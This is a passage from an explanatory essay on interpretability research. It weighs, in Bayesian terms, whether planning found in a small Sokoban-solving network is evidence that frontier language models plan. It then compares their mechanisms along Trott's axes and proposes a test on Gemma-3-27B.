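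(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.45 / 0.80 ≈ 0.56

The discovery changes the probability only a little, because it was likely either way. The size of the change depends on the ratio of the two likelihoods, here 0.9 / 0.7, or about 1.3. Had researchers searched thoroughly and found no small planners, the ratio would have been 0.1 / 0.3. On these numbers, the probability would then have fallen from 50 to 25 per cent, a larger change than the discovery produced.

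Finding more small planners of the same kind adds less evidence than it would if the findings were independent. Once one network has learned to plan in a puzzle that requires it, we should expect others to do so too, whatever is true of frontier models. Ten findings with a likelihood ratio of 1.3 each would raise the probability to about 92 per cent only if they were independent.

Researchers might edit a frontier model's representation of a future word and find that the model changes the words leading up to it. This result might have a probability of only 0.6 if the model plans, because the tools often fail, but 0.05 if it doesn't. The ratio is 12, so this one experiment would also raise the probability that the model plans from 50 to about 92 per cent.

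Small networks could also provide stronger evidence if researchers chose tasks where it is harder to predict whether a network will learn to plan. A small network that learned to plan from ordinary text, or in a game where a simple rule works nearly as well, would be better evidence that frontier models plan, because that result would be more surprising if they didn't. The best evidence that both use the same mechanism would be a shared peculiarity that other algorithms wouldn't produce. In the Sokoban network, for example, routes fade after 10 to 15 squares, and strengthening certain weights extends them. If a language model's plans faded in a similar way and a similar change extended them, the match would be unlikely to be a coincidence.

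### A test case: are plans built from both ends?

The Sokoban network extends routes forwards from boxes and backwards from targets until they meet. Someone might infer that neural networks in general build plans from both ends, including language models writing towards a planned ending.

This is already doubtful for small networks, because some path-finding transformers work back from the goal, others expand from every node at once, and others may follow distances without building a route. The table applies Trott's axes to the Sokoban network and to the language models in which researchers have found some preparation for a later word.

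| Axis | Sokoban network | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Pieces of route grow from both ends and join | A later word shapes earlier ones, but nobody has shown pieces growing towards each other |
| Positional | On the squares of the route, with copies in several layers | At the line break in some models and at the rhyme's source in others |
| Developmental | Competition between routes appears in the first 1 per cent of training | Larger models generally do better, but there are no measurements during training |
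| Relational | Each square of a route activates the next, in either direction | Features for "accountant" activate features for "an", one step back |
| Configurational | The same small grids of weights work at every square | No known counterpart |

The claim fails on the functional axis, which Trott treats as the minimum. Claude 3.5 Haiku represented "rabbit" at the line break, but it could then have written the rest of the line from left to right, choosing each word to suit that ending, without building a chain of words back from it. The closest match is on the relational axis, where "accountant" affects the word before it in roughly the way that a target affects the square before it, but this match covers only one step.

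A more abstract version of the claim, that a network's representation of the ending influences earlier steps, fits both cases. But this is close to the definition of backward planning, so it adds little to saying that both networks plan.

Researchers could test the stronger version on Gemma-3-27B, which has public weights and holds information about the coming rhyme at the line break. If the model builds a line from both ends, features for the last word should appear first, followed by features for the words just before it, while the middle of the line is still undecided. Suppressing the features for the last word should then remove the features for the words just before it without changing the planned opening. If the features for those preceding words appear only when the model is about to write them, the model represents the ending in advance but does not build backwards from it.
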